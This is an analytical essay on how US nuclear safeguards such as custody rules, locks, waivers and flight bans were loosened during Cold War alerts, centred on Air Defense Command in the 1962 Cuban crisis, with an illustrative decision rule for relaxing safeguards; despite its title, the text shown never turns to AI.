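# How nuclear safeguards were loosened during Cold War alerts, and what that implies for AI safety settings

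## Nuclear safeguards and what an alert changes

On 22 October 1962, a few hours before President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Continental Air Defense Command ordered the 25th Air Division, in the Pacific Northwest, to send interceptors carrying nuclear weapons to other airfields. Until then, such flights had been allowed only at a higher level of alert, so the division's director of operations thought the order was a mistake, and the division called back to check. Headquarters repeated the order and the division carried it out, according to an official history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command (ADC) that The Black Vault has posted online.

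Nuclear safeguards are the devices, rules and procedures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They range from a safety pin in a rocket igniter to laws on who may hold a warhead. Many work by adding delay or by keeping people and weapons apart. An alert reduces delay and brings people and weapons together, so alerts and these safeguards interfere with each other. Between the Berlin crisis of 1948 and the Korean tensions of the 1970s, the United States put its forces on alert almost routinely, as the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) recounts.

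### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they should never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the conflict between these demands its usual name, the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained why neither demand can take absolute priority. An enemy who believed that a first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single detonation that nobody ordered could start an escalation with no obvious end.

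Measures that help with one demand tend to hurt the other. If a president authorizes lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, an enemy gains less by destroying the capital, but a confused officer in the middle of a battle is more likely to fire one. Feaver saw no single best answer and thought leaders have to revisit the balance as technology and opponents change.

Positive control covers the measures that make sure weapons are used when properly ordered, and negative control covers those that prevent their use without a proper order. The US Air Force has also used "positive control" in another sense. According to the National Security Archive, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, gave that name to a system that kept bombers on alert in their orbits unless they received a coded order to attack.

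Some arrangements both prevent unauthorized launches and protect valid ones. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes one used for today's Minuteman III missile. Two separate crews must each send a "launch vote" before a missile will fly, so one rogue crew cannot start a war. The same network lets several crews override one that tries to block a valid launch.

### The layers of protection around 1962

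The oldest safeguard kept the warheads out of military hands. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), held the finished weapons and released them to the armed forces on the president's authority. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in this process, and the next year President Eisenhower approved an automatic transfer. Once any of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the custodians would hand over their weapons without anyone asking the president again. In February 1959 Eisenhower directed that the military take custody of all the weapons dispersed to its commands, which left the AEC with only a central reserve. A revised agreement in March 1960 tightened control of that reserve. Field commanders could no longer trigger its release, which now required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or higher authority with an authenticating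 code word. The Nautilus Institute (2015) has published the Defense Department's formerly secret history of these arrangements.

By 1962, then, civilian custody offered little protection, and much depended on physical separation. The Defense Department history describes how this worked for slower weapons in NATO, such as short-range missiles and heavy artillery. In peacetime, the warheads were stored apart from the missiles. In an advanced state of alert, a senior US commander could authorize crews to fit the warheads to their carriers, but an American custodian still held back one part that each weapon needed to detonate. In older designs, this part was a capsule of nuclear material. In newer "sealed-pit" designs, where the nuclear material sat permanently inside, it was an arming plug. The custodian would insert the part only after an authenticated order to fire.

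For forces that had to react quickly, the Defense Department changed the sequence "in the interests of time". Some Nike Hercules air defence missiles had to stand on their launchers with warheads fitted, so US custodians kept the arming plug, the motor igniters and the firing console. Holding back a vital part was not practical for the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. Launching them took two keys, one held by an officer of the host country and one by an American, and the official historian wrote that US custody "hung by the thin thread" of a single key.

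In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to place allied strike aircraft on quick reaction alert with complete American weapons aboard. Members of Congress objected, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that nobody had told it at the time. The dispute was about what counts as possession. Senator Clinton Anderson held that the United States shared custody as soon as crews hung a bomb on an allied plane. Representative Chet Holifield would accept an American guard beside an aircraft on the ground, but thought custody ended once the plane took off. The State and Defense Departments answered that custody held as long as it would take an act of force to obtain the weapon without authorization. This happened in peacetime, in 1960 and early 1961, when the pressure to react quickly was already driving such decisions.

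The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, so misuse requires two people to conspire and a mistake has to get past both of them. The rule has an obvious gap in a single-seat fighter, where the pilot is alone with the weapon. This gap was significant because nuclear weapons for air defence made up as much as one-fifth of the American arsenal in 1961, according to a figure the National Security Archive takes from the historian Christopher Bright.

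Weapon safety rules govern how crews store, move, load and fly the weapons. For example, the 25th Air Division's instructions of 24 October 1962 covered flights that carried extra nuclear rockets to a dispersal base. Ground crews were to leave the igniter safety pins in and take out the cartridges that eject the weapon from the aircraft. Pilots were to fly only by day, and over water or thinly settled land where they could. One squadron commander thought it was wrong to remove the cartridges, because a pilot in trouble could not then jettison the weapon. The safer choice depended on whether one was more worried about releasing a weapon by accident or crashing with it aboard.

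Physical arming barriers are inside the weapon. Feaver describes sensors that prevent a nuclear explosion unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of physical effects of a real attack, such as spin and change of altitude. The sensors protect against accidents, such as a bomb falling off a loading trolley, but hardly at all against misuse, because a crew that flies a correct attack without orders produces the same sequence.

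A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that guards against misuse by keeping a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. After touring bases in Europe in late 1960, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee recommended PALs for every weapon in NATO Europe. Feaver dates the use of PALs on weapons near potential battlefields to the later part of the Cold War, and in October 1962 most American weapons had no PALs.

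The last layer is in the launch system. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) calls the rule for bombers "fail safe": crews would take off on warning, fly to a set point and turn for home unless they received the "go" word. Launching Minuteman missiles required several people in separate places to agree. In the present system that Wiese describes, an enable code first makes the missile ready to accept a launch command, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol. Then both members of a crew in an underground launch control center turn their keys and switches together, and a second crew elsewhere does the same. The enable code is part of the launch system, not a lock in the warhead. The first Minutemen also required several crews to agree. They were entering service during the crisis, and Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counted eight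 operational on 3 November.

### DEFCON levels and what a rise changes

The Pentagon devised the defense readiness condition, or DEFCON, in 1959 so that commanders could raise alert levels together. The scale runs from 5, the normal state, to 1, war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, it was first used in May 1960, when a summit in Paris collapsed over the downing of an American U-2 spy plane and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates moved from DEFCON 4 to 3, a step he thought "prudent".

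Commands can be at different DEFCON levels at the same time, and their everyday levels differ. On 22 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs declared DEFCON 3 worldwide. SAC, whose everyday level was 4, then went to DEFCON 2 and stayed there until 21 November. A memorandum by the Air Force Chief of Staff, Curtis LeMay, published by the National Security Archive (2020), records the decision to go to DEFCON 2. The 25th Air Division's everyday level was 5, and it was still at 5 when the order came to disperse with nuclear weapons. Its headquarters had separately raised the readiness of the weapons that morning, and the division's historian found the combination "a little unusual". The DEFCON number is therefore only a rough guide to what crews are doing with their weapons.

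The most visible change in an alert is that more weapons leave storage. Norris gives 2,962 nuclear weapons for SAC at its peak on 4 November. As a rough comparison, a Pentagon table he cites listed 1,512 weapons in the whole strategic alert force at the end of June. Operational intercontinental missiles rose from 132 to 182. The 182 included nine at test and training sites in California that had gained an emergency launch capability. In the Pacific, ground crews loaded quick reaction aircraft with nuclear weapons on 22 October and kept them ready for immediate launch until 1 November.

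During an alert, crews also move closer to the weapons and have less time. Under an order that took effect in 1962, Air Defense Command already kept a third of its aircraft at 15 minutes' notice or less, most of them with nuclear weapons. Two hours after the dispersal order, the 25th Air Division had every serviceable interceptor at that notice. Its radar squadrons began operating around the clock and cancelled all preventive maintenance and equipment testing. The quality of warning depends on that maintenance, though few people would list it among the nuclear safeguards.

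Authority also tends to pass to lower-level commanders during an alert. Eisenhower had already given advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, so for interceptors part of this shift came before any alert. In Europe the supreme commander could increase the number of weapons on aircraft in periods of tension. In a non-nuclear example, on 29 October 1962 ADC issued conditional orders calling all 26 of the Air National Guard's air defence squadrons into federal service. It let division and sector commanders put the orders into effect if they determined that a state of war or national emergency existed. None of the squadrons was called up.

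### Four routes by which a safeguard loosens

Sometimes an alert loosens safeguards without anyone breaking a rule. Under the alert plan, crews load weapons, mate warheads or move aircraft at a certain point, and the weapons lose the protection of storage. NATO's procedure for mating warheads worked this way, and so did the interceptor dispersal, which followed an annex to an existing ADC plan. Senior officers approve such plans long before a crisis, but the people who carry them out may still be surprised, as the call from the 25th Air Division suggests.

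A written waiver permits a departure from a safety rule for a limited time or a particular purpose. On 23 October the same division was short of ejection cartridges and waived a command rule against using a cartridge more than once. Because a written waiver usually records its date, scope and issuing office, it is the easiest kind of loosening to trace.

Improvisation by a unit is much harder to trace, because a crew that rigs a faster way to launch has no reason to report it. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to get around the restrictions. The senior commanders may never hear of the workaround, or may hear of it without understanding what it does.

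Finally, a lock can be installed but left ineffective. A former launch officer has claimed that a Minuteman enable code was set to all zeros, which the Air Force denies. An inspector who only counted locks would not notice that such a lock was ineffective. Feaver argues more generally that the rules about who holds the codes matter more than the hardware, and that the people who apply the rules matter more than either.

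Accidents and false alarms are a separate danger, because they can happen with every safeguard intact. A bomber carrying a weapon can crash even when its crew has followed every instruction. A radar can show an attack that isn't happening, and a president who believes it can give a valid order to retaliate, which the codes and keys will allow, as intended. The Hudson Institute notes that false alarms have occurred, though none has led to catastrophe. The close calls that Sagan assembled from formerly classified archives in *Limits of Safety* are therefore evidence of loosened safeguards only where somebody had relaxed one beforehand. The dangers can still compound, because a false warning leaves hours to discover the error when warheads are in storage but may leave only minutes when they are already on the aircraft.

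## Why alerts favour readiness over protection against misuse

In peacetime, the people who run nuclear forces worry mostly about a weapon going off without an order. In a crisis they must also worry that an enemy will strike first and that a proper order will never reach the crews. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, a chapter in an Institute of Medicine volume on nuclear war, Steinbruner (1986) argued that if commanders kept every peacetime restriction in an advanced crisis, an enemy could defeat them decisively by destroying the central authorities whose permission was needed to fire. Many weapons would survive such an attack, but without the organization that directs them. He cited estimates that either side could disable the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its arsenal. Armed forces therefore shift the balance as a crisis deepens, from negative control, which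 prevents unauthorized use, toward positive control, which ensures that authorized orders are carried out.

Alert procedures set out part of this shift in advance. Steinbruner thought the rest was "necessarily spontaneous", because nuclear operations were too dispersed, and depended too much on the circumstances of individual weapons commanders, for anyone to direct them from the centre. A president who orders an alert therefore also sets off changes that nobody has listed. Steinbruner's examples from 1962 were a reconnaissance plane that strayed into Soviet airspace, Navy operations against submarines that Kennedy's advisers had not known about in advance, and tactical air preparations in the southern United States that ran ahead of decisions in Washington. In his account, nobody removed a safeguard from a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, so they are better evidence that activity escapes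 central control in a crisis than that safeguards are loosened.

### Where the theorists differ

Paul Bracken of Yale, known for his book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), put more weight on the command system's complexity than on the enemy's ability to destroy it. His later essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, argued that both superpowers had tied warning sensors, command posts and weapons together so tightly that a small disturbance in one place could set off reactions everywhere. In 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a false report of a missile attack. Crews readied about a hundred B-52 bombers for takeoff, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

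In peacetime, layers of checks dampen such reactions, and Bracken thought they worked well. The North American air defence command, NORAD, and other commands safely handled some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. But a higher alert removes some or all of these checks. "That, after all, is what it means to go on alert," he wrote. His evidence comes mostly from peacetime, so his claim about full alert is an extrapolation.

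Steinbruner's and Bracken's accounts imply different remedies. If the main problem is that an enemy can destroy the command system, as Steinbruner argues, sturdier command posts and radios should let leaders keep negative control for longer. If the main problem is tight coupling, as Bracken argues, more sensors and faster links could make it worse.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that much of the shift towards readiness happened before any alert. In *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (1993), he argued that vulnerable command systems had led both superpowers to adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Vulnerability had also made both sides prone to delegate the authority to launch. Blair, who talked to Russian launch officers as well as American experts, judged the Soviet system generally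 more tightly controlled than the American one, though also vulnerable to attack.

In *Guarding the guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver examined who should hold power over nuclear weapons. He traced the custody of American weapons from 1945 and asked how far civilians controlled each part of nuclear operations. He calls a system "assertive" if the central authorities keep the ability to fire and "delegative" if commanders in the field have it. In those terms, an alert that gives crews usable weapons also moves power from civilians to officers, whatever its effect on readiness.

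Scott Sagan examined alerts in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (*International Security*, 1985). His later book *Limits of Safety* disputed the optimism that an apparently excellent safety record had encouraged. The sociologist Charles Perrow credited Sagan with advancing the debate between two schools. "Normal accidents" theorists hold that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail whatever their operators do, while "high reliability" theorists hold that good organization can keep them safe. Bracken's reasoning is close to that of the normal accidents school.

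Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, treats the problem as one of timing. He argues that all nuclear states cede the ability to use their weapons at some point, whether or not they also cede the authority. He expects Pakistan and North Korea to do so early in a crisis, and China only very late in a war. Pakistan appears to keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime under tight central control. If the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range missiles and send them toward the front, perhaps with nothing left to stop their crews from firing. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, likewise argues that states that delegate early in a crisis endanger strategic stability.

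The Cold War United States fits the theory less well because, in Narang's account, it had already delegated much of its force in peacetime. Bomber crews on airborne alert could physically drop their weapons, and submarine crews could fire without hearing from Washington. An American alert therefore had fewer controls left to loosen than a Pakistani one would have today. The loosening could still be considerable. In October 1962, for example, interceptors flew to dispersal bases with nuclear weapons. Narang offers his classifications of states as hypotheses, since most states keep their command arrangements secret.

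### A simple decision rule

The trade-off behind all this fits into one line. The rule below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Relax a safeguard when

p · d · V > u · H

where:

- p is the believed chance that a firing order comes in the period;
- d is the added chance that the safeguard blocks the order or fatally delays it;
- V is the loss from that failure;
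- u is the chance of unauthorized or accidental use that the safeguard prevents in the period;
- H is the harm of that use.

The left side is the expected harm from keeping the safeguard, and the right side is the expected harm from removing it. Suppose that V equals H, so that a failed retaliation is as bad as an unordered detonation, and that d is 0.02, so that the safeguard would cause one valid order in fifty to fail. V and H then cancel, leaving only p · d to compare with u.

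| | p | p · d | u | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.000001 | 0.00000002 | 0.000001 | Keep |
| Crisis | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | Relax |

In peacetime the risk of misuse is 50 times the risk of a ruined order, but in the crisis the risk of a ruined order is 20 times the risk of misuse. The safeguard and the decision-maker's values are the same in both rows. The decision-maker believes misuse has become ten times likelier in the crisis, but also believes an order has become ten thousand times likelier, which outweighs the rise in misuse. With u at its crisis level, the choice switches to readiness once p passes 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

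So a careful officer could relax a safeguard in a crisis without being reckless or betraying anyone's trust. But the rule has several weaknesses, and most of them would lead officers to relax safeguards too readily.

### What the rule leaves out

The risk of misuse, u, may rise by much more than ten times in a crisis, because crews are tired and more weapons are loaded. It would reverse the choice in the table only if it reached 0.0002, 200 times the peacetime figure. Doubling the number of loaded weapons would only double u, so fatigue, haste and unfamiliar work would have to raise it another hundredfold. Nobody has measured how much they add. Narang worries most about forces that seldom handle assembled weapons and would have to learn during a war scare.

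The value of each layer of protection also depends on the others. If two independent barriers each stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, together they let through one attempt in 10,000. With one barrier removed, one attempt in 100 gets through, and with both removed, every attempt does. An officer who waives the second barrier without knowing that the first is already gone underestimates the added risk a hundredfold. If headquarters waives a rule while a crew elsewhere rigs a shortcut, the combination may be a bad mistake even though each may have reasoned correctly from what they knew.

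People can also badly misjudge how likely an order is, and a crisis makes it seem more likely. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez and Hungarian crises, the American command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Because the reports arrived together, they looked like a single attack. Bracken relates that General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared these events might set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant all-out nuclear strikes. In fact, the jets were swans, the fighters were a smaller escort bringing Syria's president home, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise.

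A lack of information can also raise the estimate of p. According to material quoted by Barrett, NORAD took sabotage and jamming seriously enough to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. In 1962, the 25th Air Division's squadrons cancelled maintenance to keep radars running, which would tend to cause such outages. Training can raise the estimate too. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled waiting in a Minuteman post during the 1973 alert for the order to fire, which hundreds of hours in launch simulators had taught his crew to expect. In the worked example, anyone who overestimates p more than twentyfold relaxes a safeguard that should stay in place.

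Under the rule, the decider's choice also doesn't affect p, but loosening may itself change it. Perkovich (2026) lists three reasons for changing a nuclear posture: to prepare a launch, to signal how serious matters are, or to help the forces survive an attack. A rival may see the same movements in each case, and Steinbruner thought the United States could not put its forces on alert without the public finding out. We can allow for this by adding the harm of the extra war risk to the right side of the rule. If that war would be as bad as V and H, relaxing becomes the wrong choice once it raises the real chance of an order by more than 0.00019, which in the example means from 1 percent to 1.019 percent. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the rule, because no commander could rule out so small an effect.

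Readiness can also lower the risk of war by making an attack look hopeless. In 1970 Harold Brown, later defence secretary, thought being able to launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive", according to documents described by the National Security Archive (2019). But while satellites can detect bombers leaving their bases, a waived two-person rule or an open lock is normally invisible from outside. Loosening such safeguards may speed up a launch, but it adds little to deterrence unless the enemy finds out.

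V is smaller when forces can survive a first strike, because a blocked order can then be sent again after a delay. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) makes this point about submarines at sea. An enemy cannot readily attack them, so there is no comparable pressure to launch their missiles on warning. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, apparently reasoned similarly. A witness quoted by the National Security Archive remembered him telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it took 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure enough survived.

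This helps only to a limited extent because, by Steinbruner's figures, the command system would fail long before the weapons did. A submarine that survives but receives no messages is useful only if its crew can fire without one. By Narang's account, American crews could. Their submarines reduced the pressure to act quickly in a crisis, but the barrier against misuse was weaker at all times. Hermann, writing in the 1980s, reported that specialists generally agreed both superpowers would be more stable if their command systems, as well as their weapons, could survive an attack. The situation may have worsened since then. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) sees growing threats to command systems around the world and expects states to respond by taking risky steps to protect their arsenals.

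The choice also depends on who makes it. An unordered detonation harms whole countries, but an officer whose unit fails to fire when ordered may feel that failure far more directly. If such an officer counts only a tenth of H, the point at which relaxing looks worthwhile falls from one chance in 2,000 to one in 20,000. Feaver's question about civilian and military control matters here because two people can agree on every probability and still choose differently. A civilian leader is not necessarily the safer judge, since he or she may know very little about what a given safeguard does.

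Finally, the rule covers a single period, so it assumes the safeguard comes back when the danger has passed. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, describe an American arrangement where it would not. Today's safeguards hold firmly until the president first orders a strike. The president then has reasons to send codes for back-up strikes as well, in case missiles fail or communications break down. The broadest of these, the universal unlock code, would let missile and submarine crews fire all their weapons without further authorization. Ten people control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two launch "votes" are enough to launch them.

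Taking that ability back requires new codes, which someone has to carry to every base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines might need weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues therefore put the sharpest loss of negative control after the first order, whereas Bracken put it at the highest levels of alert. The delay also matters during an alert. If the period in the example is one day and u stays at its crisis level, relaxing a safeguard for one dangerous day is a net loss if it stays off for more than twenty days.

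### The ratchet argument

Bracken's larger fear was that each side's alert would escalate the other's. One side's sensors pick up a threatening movement almost at once. Its meaning is unclear, but ignoring it could be fatal, so commanders take precautions. The other side's sensors pick up these precautions, which look like a threat, and its commanders respond. In the terms of the rule, each side's loosening raises the other's p until it too has reason to loosen. Bracken imagined this escalating to dispersed warheads, attacks on submarines near each other's coasts, interference with satellites and spontaneous flight from the cities. By then leaders would see war as unavoidable and think they could choose only whether to strike first or second.

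He drew on the summer of 1914, when the European armies' mobilization plans set each other off. He wrote that the alerts worked "like ratchets", moving Europe step by step into war with no way to reverse. Political leaders lost control even though nothing had malfunctioned.

The argument rests on two claims, that an alert on one side prompts an alert on the other and that neither side can then step down. Whether the first leads to runaway escalation depends on the size of each response, because a series of ever smaller reactions dies out. The reactions died out in Bracken's own Cold War example. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, within short range of bomber bases and Washington. Strategic Air Command raised the alert level at several bases and eventually dispersed aircraft. The Soviets apparently noticed, and the submarines soon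 returned to their usual stations. Bracken anticipated this objection, noting that the incident was a single threat in quiet times and that matters could change dramatically above a certain level of alert.

That threshold remains untested, partly because the two sides did not match each other's alert measures. Podvig (2025) finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, though American bombers did. Steinbruner called the 1973 crisis one-sided with respect to nuclear weapons, and thought that in 1962 neither superpower yet had a fully developed system for managing its forces. The imbalance is some evidence that one side does not automatically match the other's alert, but it also means that two modern nuclear forces have never been at full alert against each other.

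One objection to the second claim is that leaders stepped down every time. *These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"*, in Air & Space Magazine, counts only four known worldwide rises in DEFCON, including those of 1960, 1962 and 1973, and none ended in nuclear use. In 1962 both Kennedy and Khrushchev ordered their own forces to show restraint. A nuclear alert can therefore be reversed, and the comparison with 1914 fails if taken literally.

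Four cases, however, are too few to show that the danger is small. If every worldwide alert carried a one-in-ten chance of running out of control, four in a row would still end safely about two times in three. At least a dozen regional alerts strengthen the record somewhat, but most put less strain on the system. The cases also differ from one another, and *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) criticizes the search for a single logic behind events as different as the Berlin crises and the 1970 dispute over a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. Steinbruner allowed that the uncontrolled actions of 1962 and 1973 may have helped end those crises, but he suspected that luck had played a part.

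The reply is also mostly about leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott separate three sources of risk in a nuclear confrontation: accidents, a leader's self-control, and a leader's control over other people. Every peaceful ending is evidence that leaders controlled themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that they controlled their forces. An order to stand down reverses the steps that headquarters knows about. If crews had made their own changes, as Steinbruner expected, someone at the unit had to remember to undo them.

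## Safety rules waived during the 1962 alert

In October 1962, Air Defense Command (ADC) and its divisions relaxed several safety rules by written waiver. Some waivers removed a margin of caution that headquarters had added to an ordinary rule, while others removed a basic protection. Written waivers should be easy to undo because the officers who end an alert can look up which rules to restore, but hardly any of these waivers had an end date.

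### The rules for the nuclear rocket

ADC's main nuclear weapon was the MB-1 Genie, an unguided rocket weighing more than 800 pounds. Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, one of the command's historical studies, describes the Genie safety rules that President Eisenhower signed in late 1959. Crews could not move an interceptor under its own power while it stood alert with a Genie aboard. Locks or pins held the rocket to its rack, and during loading another pin kept the motor from igniting. Seals covered the cockpit switches for selecting and arming the weapon. A pilot could break the seal on the selector switch only after confirmation that hostile aircraft were present.

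The simplest protection was to keep the rockets on the ground. From early 1957 the Joint Chiefs of Staff banned flights with live Genies except in the highest states of alert, which by 1962 meant DEFCON 1 or a declared air defence emergency. This meant that in peacetime no live Genie could fall off an aircraft or crash with one. ADC asked the Chiefs in 1957 to drop or ease the ban, citing a scientific analysis that concluded crews could adequately control the plutonium contamination from an accident. The Chiefs refused, and for more than five years the command flew no live Genies for tactical purposes.

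### Parking closer together before the crisis

The first exception to the safety rules came in late 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis, when ADC used three squadrons of the 25th Air Division to test its plan to keep a third of its interceptors at 15 minutes' notice. According to Ray, in *Interceptor Dispersal, 1961-1964*, the squadrons could do it only with rearranged shifts, much overtime, faster delivery of spare parts and permission to park nuclear-armed aircraft closer together than the rules allowed.

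ADC adopted the new alert level across its regular squadrons in February 1962. Squadrons that had typically kept two nuclear-armed interceptors on standby now kept four or six, depending on their size. Overtime grew so much that headquarters asked commanders to keep each person's work under 75 hours a week if possible. ADC relaxed one standard, giving loading crews two hours instead of one to arm the rest of a squadron in exercises, because round-the-clock alert had left fewer crews on hand at any one time.

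In October 1962, when interceptors dispersed to airfields with too little room, ADC granted "interim waivers" of the same parking distances, which limit how far one explosion can spread. Experts had judged that a Genie could not produce a full nuclear explosion unless somebody deliberately triggered it, but its conventional explosive could still go off, scatter plutonium, and perhaps set off the weapon next to it. In mid-1962 ADC ordered sandbag barricades for its storage buildings to reduce this danger, and its engineers designed a new magazine with earth-filled gaps of at least 16.5 feet between cells, but on the parking ramps it accepted less separation. Ray does not give the reduced distances, so the added risk is impossible to estimate, but the spacing was a basic protection and he mentions nothing that replaced it.

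### A margin added by headquarters

The cartridge waiver of 23 October gave up much less protection. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis, October-December 1962*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, explains that the basic technical order let crews use an ejection cartridge ten times in racks with one type of pin, or for a year in racks with another. ADC had limited each cartridge to a single use. Crews handled nuclear weapons so much more during the alert that cartridges ran short, and the 25th Air Division had to ask for authority to use them longer. It then told three fighter units to follow the technical order instead of the paragraph in ADC's manual.

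The division fell back on an existing written limit, so it gave up only the extra margin ADC had wanted. McMullen and colleagues do not explain why ADC had wanted that margin. Presumably a worn cartridge is more likely to leave a rocket stuck on its rack than to release it unexpectedly. The waiver would then mainly be a risk to reliability, and to any pilot who needed to jettison a weapon in an emergency.

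Other explosive parts in release gear had caused trouble before. On the F-89J, an older interceptor, jettison bolts fired by accident at least five times in 1958 and 1959. The accident at Ellsworth in May 1959 involved a live Genie, and only the loading trailer underneath stopped it from falling to the ground. Ray traces the accidents to short circuits in the blankets that warmed the rocket motors, so they are a reason to be careful with such parts but don't show that reusing a cartridge was dangerous.

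The shortage is perhaps more instructive than the risk. A single-use rule is easy to follow while crews rarely need cartridges, but it becomes harder with every extra load. ADC had set a rule that its supplies could support in peacetime, and the division dropped it within a day of the alert.

A shortage did not always lead to a looser rule. The dispersed rockets were supposed to be flown home for maintenance and mandatory inspections, which would have meant more flights with nuclear weapons. The division asked to inspect them at Paine Field, the dispersal base near Seattle, and ADC agreed. The inspections continued there without the extra flights, and none of the weapons went back until the crisis was over.

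Only one exception had a clear end point, and it too arose from a shortage. The 84th Fighter Group, split between two bases, did not have enough trailers for carrying and lifting nuclear rockets. On 24 October the division let it take over training trailers from the Air National Guard and repair broken crossmembers locally. The group could make these repairs only until new crossmembers arrived, and then had to replace the repaired ones.

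### Lifting rules that nobody had listed

On 27 October ADC told all its divisions that it had lifted peacetime flying limits. Division commanders could also lift any other restriction that was hampering operations. The 25th Air Division expected this to be simple, but different orders had imposed its restrictions at different times, and nobody had a complete list. The ones it found included limits on carrying drop tanks on the F-106, a rule about high-altitude suits above 50,000 feet, a system for scheduling aircraft by tail number, and various demands for data. McMullen and colleagues report that many others still needed tracing well after the alert ended.

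Someone using a blanket order like this cannot weigh what they are giving up, as they could with the cartridge waiver. The division's examples include paperwork and at least one rule that protected pilots, and a commander in a hurry could have waived both at once. Restoring the rules is just as hard, because an officer cannot check that a forgotten restriction is back in force. The division concluded that it needed to catalogue its restrictions before the next alert.

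However, there is no sign that the order waived nuclear safety rules. None of the division's examples is a nuclear safety rule. On 24 October, before the order, the division set safety conditions for the flights that carried extra rockets to Paine Field, and it imposed the same conditions when it sent the weapons home in November. The most likely explanation is that these rules were recent, specific and contained in a single message, so everyone concerned knew about them.

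### Maintenance put off

The 25th Air Division's radar squadrons cancelled preventive maintenance on the first day. The division then told its units on 23 October to run only the tests needed to confirm that equipment was working. Requests to take sets off the air kept coming. After a week the division accepted that some equipment was deteriorating and would have to run without its back-up channel while technicians repaired it.

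By 6 November, units were interpreting the rules so differently that ADC took over decisions about repairs. It weighed each repair against the time the equipment would be out of use, and advised against postponing any that would take an hour or less. On 26 November, the division again allowed routine tests and preventive work on equipment that could be back in service within 30 minutes. Normal procedures returned when the alert ended.

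The division reported fewer unscheduled outages than usual during the five weeks of deferred checks. McMullen and colleagues offer no explanation. Technicians may have disturbed working equipment less often, or five weeks may have been too short for neglect to show. Either way, the result counts against the idea that every deferred check soon brings a failure, but it is only one division's impression, given without figures.

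The strain showed more clearly in aircraft and crews. The 498th Fighter Interceptor Squadron, working from two bases, had no ground aborts in the period before 22 October but 15 in the next 20 days. Training requirements also "had to be overlooked in many cases", and on 1 November the division warned ADC that its crews would lose their proficiency within a few weeks. Two days later, a lower state of readiness freed more aircraft for training.

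The rules on maintenance and pilot training were at least partly restored before the alert ended. Commanders who wanted readiness could see the harm in relaxing them, because a failing radar or a pilot out of practice made the force less ready. But parking rules and the ban on nuclear flights protect against rare accidents, so a commander may relax them for weeks without noticing any harm.

Units sometimes did work before it was approved. At Mount Hebo in Oregon, where a storm had wrecked most of the radars, the squadron moved a height-finding set to another tower itself because approval through normal channels would have taken too long. ADC quickly approved the move, calling it unorthodox but probably justified. The set was working again by 25 October.

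### The ban on nuclear flights

The largest exception made during the alert was to the Joint Chiefs' own ban. On 22 October, the Continental Air Defense Command dispersed nuclear-armed interceptors from 28 squadrons with the Chiefs' authorization. McMullen and colleagues count 161 aircraft, and Ray counts 169. The regulations still required DEFCON 1 for such flights, but the air defence forces never went beyond DEFCON 3.

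Lifting the ban removed the main barrier against an accident in the air. Other barriers remained, including the cockpit seals and the design of the warhead. But the 25th Air Division's instructions to keep the igniter pins in and take the cartridges out date from 24 October, two days after the first interceptors had flown.

The decision also seems to have needed fewer approvals than a permanent change. Ray mentions only the Chiefs' authorization for the 1962 flights. When ADC later asked to make such flights routine, the request went to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Air Force, the Defense Department and finally the president. The Chiefs had imposed the original ban, so they were waiving their own rule. But the crisis let the armed forces set the ban aside in a day, while changing it by the ordinary route took more than a year.

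According to Ray, crews loaded and unloaded some 2,200 nuclear weapons between 22 October and December. Interceptors carried 707 of them on 517 flights totalling 350 hours, without a serious accident. Ray calls this "a dramatic tribute to the efficacy of the nuclear safety program".

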